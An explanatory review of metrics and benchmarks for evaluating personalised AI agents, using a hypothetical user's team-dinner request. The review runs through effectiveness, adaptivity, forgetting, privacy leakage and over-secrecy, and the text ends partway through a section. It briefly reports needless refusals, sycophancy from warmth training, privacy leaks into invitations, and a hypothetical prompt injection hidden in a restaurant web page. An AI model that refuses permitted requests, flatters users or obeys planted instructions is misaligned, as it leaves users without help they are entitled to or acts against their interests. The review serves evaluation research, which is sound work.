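# Evaluating personalised AI agents: effectiveness, adaptivity, robustness and risk metrics, and the trade-offs between them

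## What a personalised agent is and what its evaluation measures

A personalised AI agent is an AI system whose replies and actions depend on stored or inferred information about the individual user. Two people who type the same request can therefore get different replies, and the agent can take different actions for them. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both work this way when the relevant settings are on. Most personalised agents combine a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions, with tools such as a mailbox, calendar or web browser.

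Evaluating a personalised agent is harder than testing general ability because the correct answer depends on the user and changes when the user does. A reply that suits the user perfectly may also reveal something private to a third party. Researchers have therefore built many separate metrics, and a change that raises one score can lower another.

Maya, a hypothetical user, is vegetarian and has told her agent so. She likes short replies, which the agent has inferred from how she shortens its drafts. She takes medication for anxiety, which she mentioned once in a private chat. She used to want all her meetings online but now accepts hybrid ones. Today she asks the agent to arrange a dinner for her team and write the invitation.

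### What the agent works from

One line of notation covers what the agent does next:

aₜ ~ π(a | sₜ, hₜ, u)

The subscript t counts the steps of the exchange. The action aₜ can be a reply, a search for restaurants, a booking or a question back to Maya. The state sₜ is the situation outside the agent: her request, the entries in the team calendar and the tables still free on Thursday. The agent's internal state, hₜ, holds the conversation so far, the plan it is following and whatever it has fetched from storage. The letter u stands for the user's preferences, including hard constraints such as diet. The policy π is the rule that turns sₜ, hₜ and u into a probability for each possible action, and the sign ~ means the agent draws its action from those probabilities. If u does not affect these probabilities, the agent is generic.

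An agent can't observe u directly, so it has to estimate it. The estimate may be wrong, for example by listing Maya as a meat eater when she isn't. The agent may also fail to act on a correct estimate, for example by booking a steakhouse for Maya when its estimate shows that she doesn't eat meat.

The estimate comes from a profile, from memory, or from both. A profile is a summary of the user's attributes and preferences that the agent is given or has built ("vegetarian, leads a team, prefers short replies"). Memory consists of records of earlier interactions, which the agent can store, retrieve, revise and delete. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what each contributes in *JARVIS-Bench*. They collected 28 to 44 days of daily logs from 42 people, who also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their own habits and tastes. They then asked 54 language models to predict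 the answers. With no information about the person, the models got 34.8% right on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With the full behaviour log they got 47.2%. Adding a persona profile to the log raised this by only 3.5 points. The best score, 73.2%, came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it was also given a deliberately vague digest of the person's own survey answers.

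That comparison somewhat overstates the value of memory. The models never got the profile without the log, so the 3.5 points measure only what a profile adds when a system already has the log. A profile may add much more on its own. In addition, a language model wrote about half of the logged events to express some of the surveyed preferences through behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues removed these synthetic events and retested four models, accuracy with the log fell by 2 to 11 points, which at the upper end is a large part of a twelve-point gain.

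Preferences also differ in how the agent learned them. An explicit preference is one the user has stated, and an inferred preference is one the agent has worked out from the user's behaviour or passing remarks. ChatGPT uses both kinds. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes custom instructions, which the user writes as direct guidance, and saved memories, many of which the user has asked ChatGPT to keep. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a person who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The person stated the preference but didn't ask ChatGPT to apply it to lunch, so treating it as a standing preference is an inference. ChatGPT also shows users a memory summary, which is a profile in the sense above. Users can correct the summary, but it leaves out some of what the system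 may use.

Users differ in their tastes and also in the memory and skills their agents have accumulated. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal agent as five parts: a core model, external tools, memory about the user, learned skills (reusable procedures, such as how this user wants the weekly report built) and safety or policy constraints. In its main example, a statistics tool changes the format of the requests it accepts. For a light user the agent fails once and recovers, but a power user's agent has old notes on the tool and a reporting skill that relies on them, so the same change can spoil several unrelated pieces of work. The paper defines the quality of adaptation, Q(A, e | u), as the performance of agent A after event e for a user whose accumulated state is u, and argues that a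 score over a generic test population isn't enough. It is a position paper with a worked scenario and no experiment, but its proposal that test designers keep the event fixed and vary the user is reasonable.

### Five goals and eighteen metrics

In a survey of personalised agents, Xu and colleagues (2026) sort the metrics in use under five goals.

| Goal | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
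| Effectiveness | Discovery accuracy | Whether the agent finds out what the user wants |
| | Knowledge integration score | Whether facts about the user make it into the output |
| | Preference alignment | Fit between the output and the user's preferences or constraints |
| | Preference-aware planning accuracy | Whether multi-step plans and tool use respect preferences |
| | Preference lift | Score of a personalised reply minus that of a generic reply to the same request |
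| | Consistency score | Steadiness of style and personality over a conversation |
| | Emotional empathy | Understanding of the user's emotional state |
| Adaptivity | Adaptation success rate | Share of cases in which the agent personalises correctly after new evidence |
| | Selective forgetting | Revising or removing stored information that new evidence contradicts |
| | Interaction efficiency | Turns, questions or edits needed before the user is satisfied |
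| | Proactivity | Useful suggestions or actions that the user did not request |
| Generalisation | Out-of-domain performance | Correct use of a preference in a new kind of task |
| Robustness | Accuracy under ambiguity | Correct action when information is missing or unclear |
| | Misinformed condition performance | Spotting and rejecting a user's false premise |
| Risk | Safety rate | Safe decisions across different user profiles |
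| | Risk sensitivity | Recognising hazards in the user's circumstances |
| | Privacy leakage rate | Share of conversations with inappropriate disclosure |
| | Over-secrecy rate | Loss of usefulness through excessive caution |

Generalisation has a single metric and is discussed here together with adaptivity, since both concern old evidence about a user meeting a new situation.

The robustness metrics cover missing and false information, but not irrelevant information or information planted by an attacker. None of the eighteen metrics directly measures over-personalisation, which means using user information that should not shape the reply or giving relevant information too much weight. Sycophancy, agreeing with or mirroring the user at the expense of accuracy or balance, also has no metric of its own. Under-personalisation gets far more attention because most existing benchmarks concentrate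 on effectiveness.

Companies' own tests can lean the same way. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post about the background process that updates ChatGPT's memory with new chats and the passage of time, sets out three aims for a good memory: carry useful context into later chats, follow preferences and stay current. In the table's terms, the first two concern effectiveness and the third concerns adaptivity. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, between the 2025 and 2026 versions, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3% and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%. The gains are large, but the newer version still missed more than a quarter of the preference cases. OpenAI's post reports no test of whether better recall also brings more private detail into the wrong places.

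### How a score comes about

Evaluators have four ways to turn a reply or an action into a number:

- Automatic scoring compares the output with a known answer, for example by the share of correct choices or by word overlap with a reference text.
- Rule-based checking uses a program to test explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a vegetarian main course on the menu.
- A trained evaluator is a model built for the job of scoring; the one in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) learns its marking criteria from a user's own history.
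- An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the user's profile and rates or ranks the replies.

Many benchmarks mix these measures. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) uses accuracy for classification tasks and rates written replies from 1 to 5 on three scales: awareness of the user's preferences, alignment with them, and the general quality of the answer. The awareness scale treats mentioning a preference as the sign that the model knew of it, so an agent that picks a good vegetarian restaurant without mentioning the preference may score below one that says "since you are vegetarian". Ratings by models also track human opinion poorly. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained evaluator models reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings, about the same as the stronger LLM judges.

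When systems are scored on several metrics, often no single system is best on all of them. A trade-off occurs when changing a system to improve one metric worsens another. A system is on the Pareto front if no other system scores at least as well on every metric and better on at least one.

### The team dinner

Most of the difficulty arises because Maya's request produces two texts, a reply that only she reads and an invitation that goes to all her colleagues.

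For effectiveness, an evaluator would check that the agent found her diet in its records, chose a restaurant where a vegetarian can eat properly, and answered her briefly. To measure preference lift, the evaluator runs the same request again without her information. In a hypothetical example, a judge gives the personalised plan 4.5 out of 5 and the generic plan 3.0, so the lift is 1.5 points. The lift would be the same if the personalised plan scored 2.5 and the generic plan 1.0, but the personalised plan would still be bad, so the evaluator needs to report the absolute score as well.

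The invitation goes out in Maya's name and should sound like her. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) scores this as persona consistency, which is how well the text matches the user's personality and style, including emoji and punctuation. This score is independent of content, so an invitation that imitated Maya perfectly but mentioned her medication would still get full marks.

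Adaptivity metrics measure how the agent handles her changed preference about meetings. If the old online-only preference is still in memory, the agent may propose a dinner over video or list her as absent. Selective forgetting measures whether the newer statement has replaced the older one, and interaction efficiency measures how many times she must repeat it. Generalisation is subtler because only some preferences should carry over to other tasks. Her diet applies to restaurants as well as recipes, but her taste for short replies applies only partly to messages for colleagues, who need the date, the address and a way to report allergies. It is doubtful whether her view about meetings applies to dinners, and a good agent might simply ask her.

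Asking matters for robustness too. Maya gave no date or budget, so an agent scores higher on accuracy under ambiguity if it checks the calendar or asks her one well-chosen question than if it guesses. For the misinformed condition, an evaluator could have her say that a restaurant is fully vegetarian when its menu shows otherwise, and see whether the agent corrects her. The evaluator could also test the agent with a planted instruction, such as a line hidden in a restaurant's web page stating that Maya always books the most expensive room.

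Accurate records can still mislead an agent about what a user likes. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists known faults in Gemini's personalisation, including the case of a user who buys heavy metal concert tickets as a present for a brother and then gets suggestions for metal concerts. A steakhouse voucher that Maya bought for someone else could mislead an agent in the same way. Venkatachary also reports that the system sometimes overlooks corrections, as when a user says they don't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

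The privacy metrics apply mainly to the invitation. Contextual integrity, the view that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of its context, explains why the same fact can be fine in one text and harmful in the other. The agent may use what it knows about the medication when it talks to Maya, but her colleagues have no claim to that information. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give the example of a user who privately tells a colleague about plans to resign and later asks an assistant for an email to the manager about "future goals", and the draft announces the new job. Their leakage rate is the percentage of conversations in which the system explicitly and completely reveals the core of a secret to someone who should not have it. "Maya needs a quiet table because of her anxiety medication" would count as a leak, but "Maya needs a quiet table for health reasons" probably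 would not, though many people in her place would object to both.

The over-secrecy rate measures how often the agent makes the opposite mistake and withholds a user's information from that same user. For example, Maya asks whether the wine pairing is a problem for her, and the agent gives a generic answer even though it has her medication on record.

If Maya doesn't ask about health, an evaluator of risk sensitivity would still want a short warning, in the private reply only, because alcohol is dangerous with some medicines for anxiety. According to Venkatachary, Google aims for Gemini not to make proactive assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though it will discuss them when the user asks. Such a rule spares people unwelcome remarks about their illnesses, but it would probably also suppress the warning to Maya, since her request doesn't mention health.

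Over-personalisation could spoil the dinner even if the agent had every fact right. Gemini's known faults include what Google calls "tunnel vision". For example, a fan of coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. Maya's agent would make a similar mistake if it booked a vegetarian tasting menu for twelve people without asking the eleven who eat meat. A judge given only Maya's profile might well give that plan the highest score for alignment.

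## Effectiveness: does the agent find and serve this user's preferences?

Evaluators separately measure whether an agent discovers a preference, recalls it, applies it and satisfies the user, because they can't tell from a bad result alone which step failed. If Maya's agent books a steakhouse despite her diet, it may never have learned her diet, may have failed to retrieve it from memory or may have ignored it. A restaurant that suits her diet may still disappoint her for reasons the agent didn't consider.

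### A metric for each step

Discovery accuracy is the share of preferences that the agent identifies correctly from an interaction. If the agent writes a free list instead of choosing among options, the evaluator must count misses and false guesses separately. Suppose Maya has four relevant preferences and the agent lists five, of which three are right. It has found 3/4 of her preferences (recall), and 3/5 of its list is correct (precision). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67. False guesses lower precision but not recall, so an agent can raise its recall by guessing freely.

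Xu and colleagues list benchmarks for the knowledge integration score, and much of the scoring in them relies on word overlap with a reference text. Word overlap is weak evidence of effectiveness, because "a restaurant with no vegetarian options" overlaps almost perfectly with "a restaurant with vegetarian options".

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, define preference alignment as a weighted sum:

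PrefAlign(r) = Σⱼ wⱼ · gⱼ(r, vⱼ)

Here r is the reply, and j runs over the attributes that matter to this user for this task, such as the amount of jargon. The value vⱼ is what the user wants on that attribute, the weight wⱼ is how much she cares about it, and gⱼ is an LLM judge's grade of up to 5. The weights add up to 1. In another invented example, Maya gives brevity a weight of 0.7 and plain language 0.3, and a reply earns grades of 5 and 1. Its alignment is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, even though it ignored one of her two preferences. That may be tolerable for matters of style but not for a diet or an allergy, so hard constraints need a pass-or-fail check alongside the average.

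Preference-aware planning accuracy measures how well an agent's sequence of steps serves the user's preferences. One planning benchmark in the survey by Xu and colleagues uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the agent's plan into a reference plan. Suppose the reference plan for Maya's dinner is to check the calendar, search for restaurants with vegetarian mains, book a table and send the invitation. A plan that skips the calendar and a plan that searches for steakhouses are each one edit away from it, although Maya would not consider the two mistakes equal.

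### Discovering preferences by asking

Li and colleagues tested discovery with a new user who has no history. They took ten existing sets of test questions, ranging from competition mathematics to social reasoning, and matched the questions with 100 invented personas to make 10,000 scenarios. A simulated user answered whatever the model asked and volunteered nothing more. Each of 21 models worked under three conditions. In the baseline, it saw only the problem. In the discovery condition, its instructions told it to ask about preferences before answering, within a limit of five turns. In the oracle condition, it received the full preference profile at the start. The score for discovery is the part of the gap between baseline and oracle that the model closes by asking:

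NormAlign = 100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

A score of 100 means the model did as well by asking questions as it did when given the user's profile. A negative score means the reply it adapted after asking questions was less aligned with the user's preferences than its generic reply.

Personalisation made results worse, giving a negative score, in 61 of the 210 pairings of a model with a question set. The paper's abstract describes this as 29.0% of personalisation attempts, but each pairing sums up a model's results on a whole question set, so the share of individual replies that got worse could differ. Five models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had no negative scores, while OpenAI's o3-mini had negative scores on nine of its ten question sets. No pairing closed much more than 40% of the gap.

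A very low score can reflect a small loss in alignment, because the formula divides by the gap between oracle and baseline, which may itself be small. OpenAI's o3 scored −50.4 on a set of logic puzzles. If the full profile raises alignment only from 3.8 to 4.0 (invented numbers), a drop of 0.1 points below the baseline is enough to produce a score of −50.

Part of the problem was that the models asked too few questions, about 1.5 on average. Models that asked more tended to align better, with a correlation of 0.445. But when Li and colleagues forced models to ask a fixed number of questions, asking more improved performance on social reasoning and worsened it on mathematics and science.

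Personalisation also made the answers less accurate. The models solved 65.2% of the problems in the baseline, 61.8% with the profile and 60.1% when they had to ask, so two thirds of the drop appeared without any extra dialogue. Li and colleagues conjecture that heavy training on mathematics makes models rely on a few familiar solution paths, which fail when a user wants a different kind of explanation. The experiment can't confirm this because none of its conditions adds a similar load of instructions unrelated to the user. Extra constraints of any sort may have caused the drop.

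The tests also cover only preferences about how to explain things, not about what to recommend. The "true" profiles are uncertain because a language model chose the relevant attributes, and three human annotators who checked a sample agreed only moderately with one another (a Fleiss kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The tests date from 2025, and all 21 models are now at least a generation old.

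### Knowing a fact and acting on it

An agent with access to someone's phone hardly needs to ask about their preferences, but it has to interpret unlabelled evidence. Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) created 100 fictional people to simulate this situation in *P-ContextBench*. They started from demographic profiles that reflect the US population and gave each person a simulated life-story interview of over 100 questions. They then extracted 10,088 hidden facts from the interviews, such as illnesses, routines and goals, and scattered clues to them across 18,261 chat and calendar fragments. For example, the fragments might mention pharmacy pickups and copays, but never the name of the disease.

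The 4,810 test cases range from recovering one fact to handling a request that conflicts with the person's circumstances. In one of the conflict cases, a user feels fine this week and wonders about skipping "the little pill" for a couple of days. The model has to work out from the logs what the pill is for and then decide whether to comply, warn, ask or refuse. Each model received the complete logs, so the results don't depend on a search system. (*LUNAR* (2026) adds a condition in which its 19 models see only the relevant part of the log.)

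The table gives percentages for the model with the lowest average score among three inexpensive commercial models, and for the strongest model tested. "All three runs" is the share of cases in which the model earned full marks in every run.

| Task | GPT-5.4-mini: mean score | GPT-5.4-mini: all three runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6: mean score | Claude Sonnet 4.6: all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover a fact from one app | 79.0 | 50.9 | 94.8 | 84.9 |
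| Recover a fact from two apps | 66.2 | 22.2 | 86.0 | 59.1 |
| Track a change over time | 49.1 | 2.6 | 72.9 | 30.8 |
| Infer a personal pattern | 54.8 | 3.4 | 74.5 | 32.4 |
| Handle a conflicting request | 46.1 | 0.9 | 64.2 | 4.8 |

Brown and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of score to unreliability, meaning that a model solves a case once and fails it the next time. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mean score includes partial credit. Under all-or-nothing marking, a model that is right 64% of the time would be right three times running in at least 0.64³, or about 26%, of cases, even if its runs were independent. Sonnet 4.6 was right three times running in only 4.8% of cases. Many of its answers to conflicting requests must therefore have been only partly right, a problem that needs a different fix from inconsistency.

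The breakdown of errors supports this reading. Where models failed to track a change, 81% of the faulty answers left out a required fact about the present, and only 10% stated something wrong about it. With conflicting requests, the most common failure was not recognising the constraint (38%), while needless refusals accounted for 14% and unsafe decisions for 9%. More than doubling the irrelevant chatter in the logs lowered accuracy on the three harder kinds of task by less than one point, so finding the clues was probably not the main difficulty.

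Still, *P-ContextBench* tests recall and action on different cases. If a model approves of skipping the pill, it may have missed the illness or known about it and drawn no conclusion. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, separate these possibilities by testing each preference twice. The Know test asks directly, for instance "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test sets a task in which the allergy matters but doesn't mention it, such as planning a spring picnic. From the two results they compute a utilisation rate:

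utilisation rate = preferences that pass both tests / preferences that pass the Know test

The study tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences from 50 synthetic personas. Four were language models that read the whole conversation history, and twelve were search or memory systems built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. When users had stated a preference, GPT-4o recalled it 99.0% of the time, but acted on only 37.9% of the preferences it recalled (its utilisation rate). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest utilisation rate, at roughly two thirds.

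Recall depended heavily on how the user revealed the preference. No system recalled more than 56.1% of preferences revealed in passing, such as by a mention of sneezing in an email the user wanted polished. Preferences that the user never stated but that ran through a whole conversation were easier to recall.

A memory system can help an agent act on preferences as well as store them. Mem0, which condenses conversations into short factual notes, raised GPT-4o-mini's utilisation rate from 16.3% to 54.6%. Feng and colleagues then gave the model progressively more help in the 722 cases where it could recall a preference using Mem0 but failed to act on it. In 30.7% of these cases, supplying the original piece of conversation was enough, so the search had missed it. In 53.0%, the model succeeded only when the preference was spelled out ("This user has a pollen allergy"), so it had failed to infer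 the preference from the conversation. In the remaining 16.2%, it failed to act on even the plain statement. For preferences that users had stated outright, failed search was the most common cause. This makes sense, because a request for a picnic plan resembles a stored remark about allergies far less than a question about allergies does.

Across the systems, utilisation was lowest for health and emotional matters, where a lapse can do real harm. The exact rates are less reliable than this pattern, because a reply passes the Act test only if a judge finds that it reflects the preference better than a reply from the same model without memory. If the memoryless model happens to suggest an indoor picnic, the reply with memory has little room to improve on it and may fail even though it would serve the user well.

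### Preference lift

The Act test is a pass-or-fail version of preference lift, which evaluators usually average over many requests and users. In an invented example, two systems have these scores out of 5:

| | Generic reply | Personalised reply | Preference lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| System B | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

System B has the higher lift, but system A has the higher absolute score. A is the better choice for someone choosing an assistant, because its generic replies already score higher than B's personalised ones. Lift is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the personalisation component is worth including, though it puts A at a disadvantage because A's generic replies were only one point below the maximum score.

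Li and colleagues divide the gain by the room available for improvement, which corrects for that disadvantage but may change the ranking again. If a full profile would raise A's score to 4.3 and B's to 4.5, A has captured 67% of its possible gain and B only 40%. All of these numbers are correct, but reporting only one can make either system look better, depending on which is chosen.

Lift also depends heavily on the generic system used for comparison. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured lift with 530 participants from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. The generic model was the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. A second version was trained further on everyone's earlier ratings pooled together, and a third was also trained to adapt to the individual participant.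 The fourth model was given a description of the participant in its instructions, which is how most commercial assistants personalise.

On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the individually trained model 5.78 points higher than the generic one, and the model trained on pooled ratings 4.33 points higher than the generic one. About three quarters of the apparent gain from individual training therefore came from learning what people in general like. In a direct comparison of the two trained models, the individually trained one scored only 1.46 points higher.

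The model with the user description did worse than the generic model. Its odds of being a participant's favourite after one reply were 0.80 times as high, and its ratings were 3.61 points lower. Reply length may explain part of this gap. First replies averaged 262 characters for the model with the description, 306 for the generic model and 355 for the trained models, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the penalty in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant, while the individually trained model still had an advantage over the generic one. These are small models by today's standards, and a stronger model might make better use of a description. But the same confound applies to any lift score, because if personalisation changes the length of replies, the evaluator may be measuring length.

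### Does satisfaction mean benefit?

Every number in *PRISM-X* records a user's opinion of a conversation just after it ended. For many requests, that opinion is a fair proxy for benefit, and no better judge than the user is available. Because the same reply can please one person and annoy another, *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives its automated judges a profile of the user. But users' stated preferences often differ from what their behaviour suggests. In Kirk and colleagues' data, the model that participants said they preferred matched the one their behaviour favoured (which model they addressed first, how much they wrote) in only 30% to 39% of cases, where chance would give 25%.

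The doubt is greatest for emotional empathy and the consistency score, the two effectiveness metrics that concern manner. A judge who reads a transcript can tell whether a reply sounds understanding, but not whether the user is better off a month later, and a large trial suggests that the two do not always occur together.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to chat with a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cool and formal. Participants rated the warm versions 7.4 points out of 100 more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable, but the difference in helpfulness was only 0.2 points, well within chance. The lead in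 engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. People felt somewhat better right after talking to a warm version, but after a month the researchers found no effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. Participants who had the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended.

Warmth in this trial included jokes, simulated feelings and claims of personal experience, which go beyond the understanding and compassion that an empathy metric rewards. A reply that was considerate without these features might do better. Even so, ratings collected after the first session would have strongly favoured the warm versions, and the later health measures would not have justified that preference. Empathy may also reduce accuracy. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), such training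 also makes models more sycophantic. The model that rewrote replies in a warmer style was instructed to keep every factual detail unchanged.

Remembering the user didn't produce a benefit in the four-week trial either. The trial varied whether the model could see earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100 with access and 33.0 without, but access didn't affect how likeable, engaging or helpful they found it, or their wellbeing.

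*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports a similar result from 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot had summaries of their earlier sessions; for the second, it had a profile from a questionnaire; for the third, it had neither. Both personalised groups clearly noticed the personalisation, but they did not rate the chatbot as more competent or its replies as more appropriate than the third group did. All three groups found the chatbot more useful as the days passed, and personalisation did not speed that up.

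After the first session, the personalised groups were even less inclined to take the advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But the group with conversation summaries was just as reluctant on day one, when there were no earlier conversations to summarise. The instructions to personalise may therefore have caused the effect by changing the chatbot's manner, regardless of what it knew. The study also did not assess whether the advice was good, so taking less of it isn't necessarily a loss.

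The evidence for and against consistency is weaker. A steady style is useful when the agent writes in the user's name, as with Maya's invitation, because colleagues would notice a sudden change of voice. Its value in ordinary conversation is less clear, and neither trial tested it. It makes sense to report empathy and consistency as measures of experience, separate from any combined effectiveness score, and to count them as benefits only when they are accompanied by a better later outcome, such as fewer corrections, a finished task or improved wellbeing some weeks later.

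## Adaptivity and generalisation: updating, forgetting and carrying preferences to new tasks

Maya used to want all her meetings online but now accepts hybrid ones, so an agent that served her well last year may serve her badly now. Many effectiveness tests would miss this because they fix the user's preferences before scoring begins. Adaptivity metrics measure whether the agent adjusts when a preference changes, how long that takes and how much work the user has to do. Generalisation metrics measure whether the agent applies the same preference when the task changes.

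### Answering correctly after a change

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonaMem, a benchmark that measures the adaptation success rate. It contains generated histories of up to 60 conversations between a chatbot and each of 20 invented people whose tastes change over time. Models read a history and choose the best of four replies to a new message from the user. The wrong replies use outdated or irrelevant information.

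The best of the 15 models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, got 52% right overall. The average over all models varied widely with the kind of question:

| What the reply had to do | Average accuracy (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| Recall why a preference changed | 72% |
| Trace how a preference changed over time | 62% |
| Recall a fact the user had shared | 46% |
| Recognise the latest preference | 43% |
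| Recommend something that fits current preferences | 43% |
| Apply what it knows of the user to a new kind of task | 36% |
| Suggest something the user hasn't tried | 18% |

An overall adaptation success rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. Models were better at retelling the history of a preference than at using its latest version, which resembles the gap between knowing and acting that Feng and colleagues measured. Jiang and colleagues suggest that retelling every update makes a model reason through the changes. Models scored below chance on new suggestions, perhaps because a reply that repeats something familiar looks more personal.

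These models date from early 2025 or before. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and compares several ways of giving them access to the user's history. None was best for everything; a continually updated text summary helped with broad, stable preferences, while letting the model search the records itself helped with tasks that involved a lot of searching.

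### Replacing old information

For selective forgetting, Xu and colleagues name the benchmark MemoryAgentBench (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025, *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*). The agent receives a long list of numbered facts, piece by piece, in which later statements contradict earlier ones. Its instructions are to treat higher-numbered facts as newer and to use the newest when facts conflict. Some questions require a single fact, such as the country where a tool was created, while others require a chain of facts, such as the place where someone's spouse died.

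The longest list has about 262,000 tokens (word fragments). GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored highest on it, with 78% on single facts and 28% on chains. The older GPT-4o-mini scored 45% and 5% when it read the list directly, but only 18% and 2% when it used the memory system Mem0. Much of the difficulty came from length. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 80% of the chain questions correctly on a 6,000-token list but 14% on a 32,000-token list.

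Some of the low scores on chains come from the answer key. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote a simple program without machine learning that keeps only the newest statement about each fact and looks up the answers. It answered 80.25% of the benchmark's 800 questions correctly. For 67 of the questions it missed, it could reach the official answer only through statements that newer ones had replaced. In one case, the list first gives New Delhi as the capital of India and later gives Grosseto, an Italian town, yet the official answer is New Delhi. An agent that forgets exactly as instructed gets such questions wrong. They make up 34 of the 100 chain questions on the longest list, so it would score only about 66% there.

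Forgetting is still a problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 200 of the 800 questions wrong, including 98 that the simple program solved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test dedicated memory systems such as Mem0, so it is unclear how their findings apply to those.

A more basic limitation is that "the newest statement wins" is a poor rule for people. If Maya asks for online meetings this week because she has a cold, the agent shouldn't replace her general preference. *PACMI* (2026) also points out that a memory too stale to support current decisions may still be valid as a historical record. If Maya asks why last year's meetings were all online, an agent that deleted the old preference can't tell her. The paper also argues that when a fact changes, an agent should re-examine memories that depend on it, such as earlier restaurant suggestions. MemoryAgentBench measures neither ability.

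### Changes the user never states

People often don't say that a preference has changed. *STALE* (2026) tests whether agents notice that a new observation invalidates an older memory when the two have little wording in common. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem over six months of simulated conversation with each of 360 users. The users mention life events that change some of their preferences, but don't state the new preferences. For example, one user enjoys Socratic discussion but wants direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive. Models choose among five replies to a later message, and where a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

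Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. This is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models, some of them also among the 25, had all answered wrongly without the history. Comparisons within the test are more informative than these raw scores. On average, 29.2% of errors fell on the outdated reply, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Both differences appeared in all 25 models, but they are small, and most of the difficulty was present even when preferences had not changed.

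A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence of a failure to update. For 200 questions, the researchers gave the models only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history, so difficulty finding the right conversations doesn't explain their errors. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The conversations described the event, but the models hadn't inferred what it meant for the user's preferences. People can usually make this inference. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three annotators picked the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases.

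Better search is unlikely to solve this. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while picking parts of the history at random would have found it for 22.1%. A conversation about a promotion shares few words with a later question about being respected or liked.

Agents can also update too readily. To set realistic rates of change for their simulation, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated preferences that a planned experience might affect, before it and again two weeks later. Only 17.5% of the 470 experiences were followed by a substantial shift, defined as two to five of six ratings moving by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The rate may be higher for unplanned events such as illness or redundancy, but an agent that revised its view of the user after every new experience would usually be wrong.

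*HorizonBench* doesn't penalise an agent much for updating too readily, because 59% of its questions concern preferences that have changed. An agent that never updated could score at most 41%, yet in the human study four out of five experiences were followed by no substantial shift in preferences. A developer who tuned an agent on the benchmark alone could end up with one that overreacts. A fairer test would include many events that change nothing and would report missed updates and false updates separately.

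Fast updating and stability also conflict when the evidence is behaviour. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes ten tasks in which a user's recent choices depart from a longer habit, such as a traveller who mostly booked window seats but has booked aisle seats for some months. The agent should follow the recent trend in these tasks, but in real life a temporary knee injury could also explain the aisle seats. *CAPTURE* (2026) lets the agent ask the user about an apparent change, as well as accept or reject it. Asking also helps when an attacker may have planted the new memory.

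### When stored procedures depend on preferences

An agent may record a new preference correctly but still act on the old one because it is built into a saved procedure. Suppose Maya's agent learned to arrange meetings when she wanted them all online: it finds a free slot, creates a video link and sends the invitation. She now accepts hybrid meetings, so the procedure sometimes needs to book a room as well, but updating the agent's note about her preference doesn't add that step.

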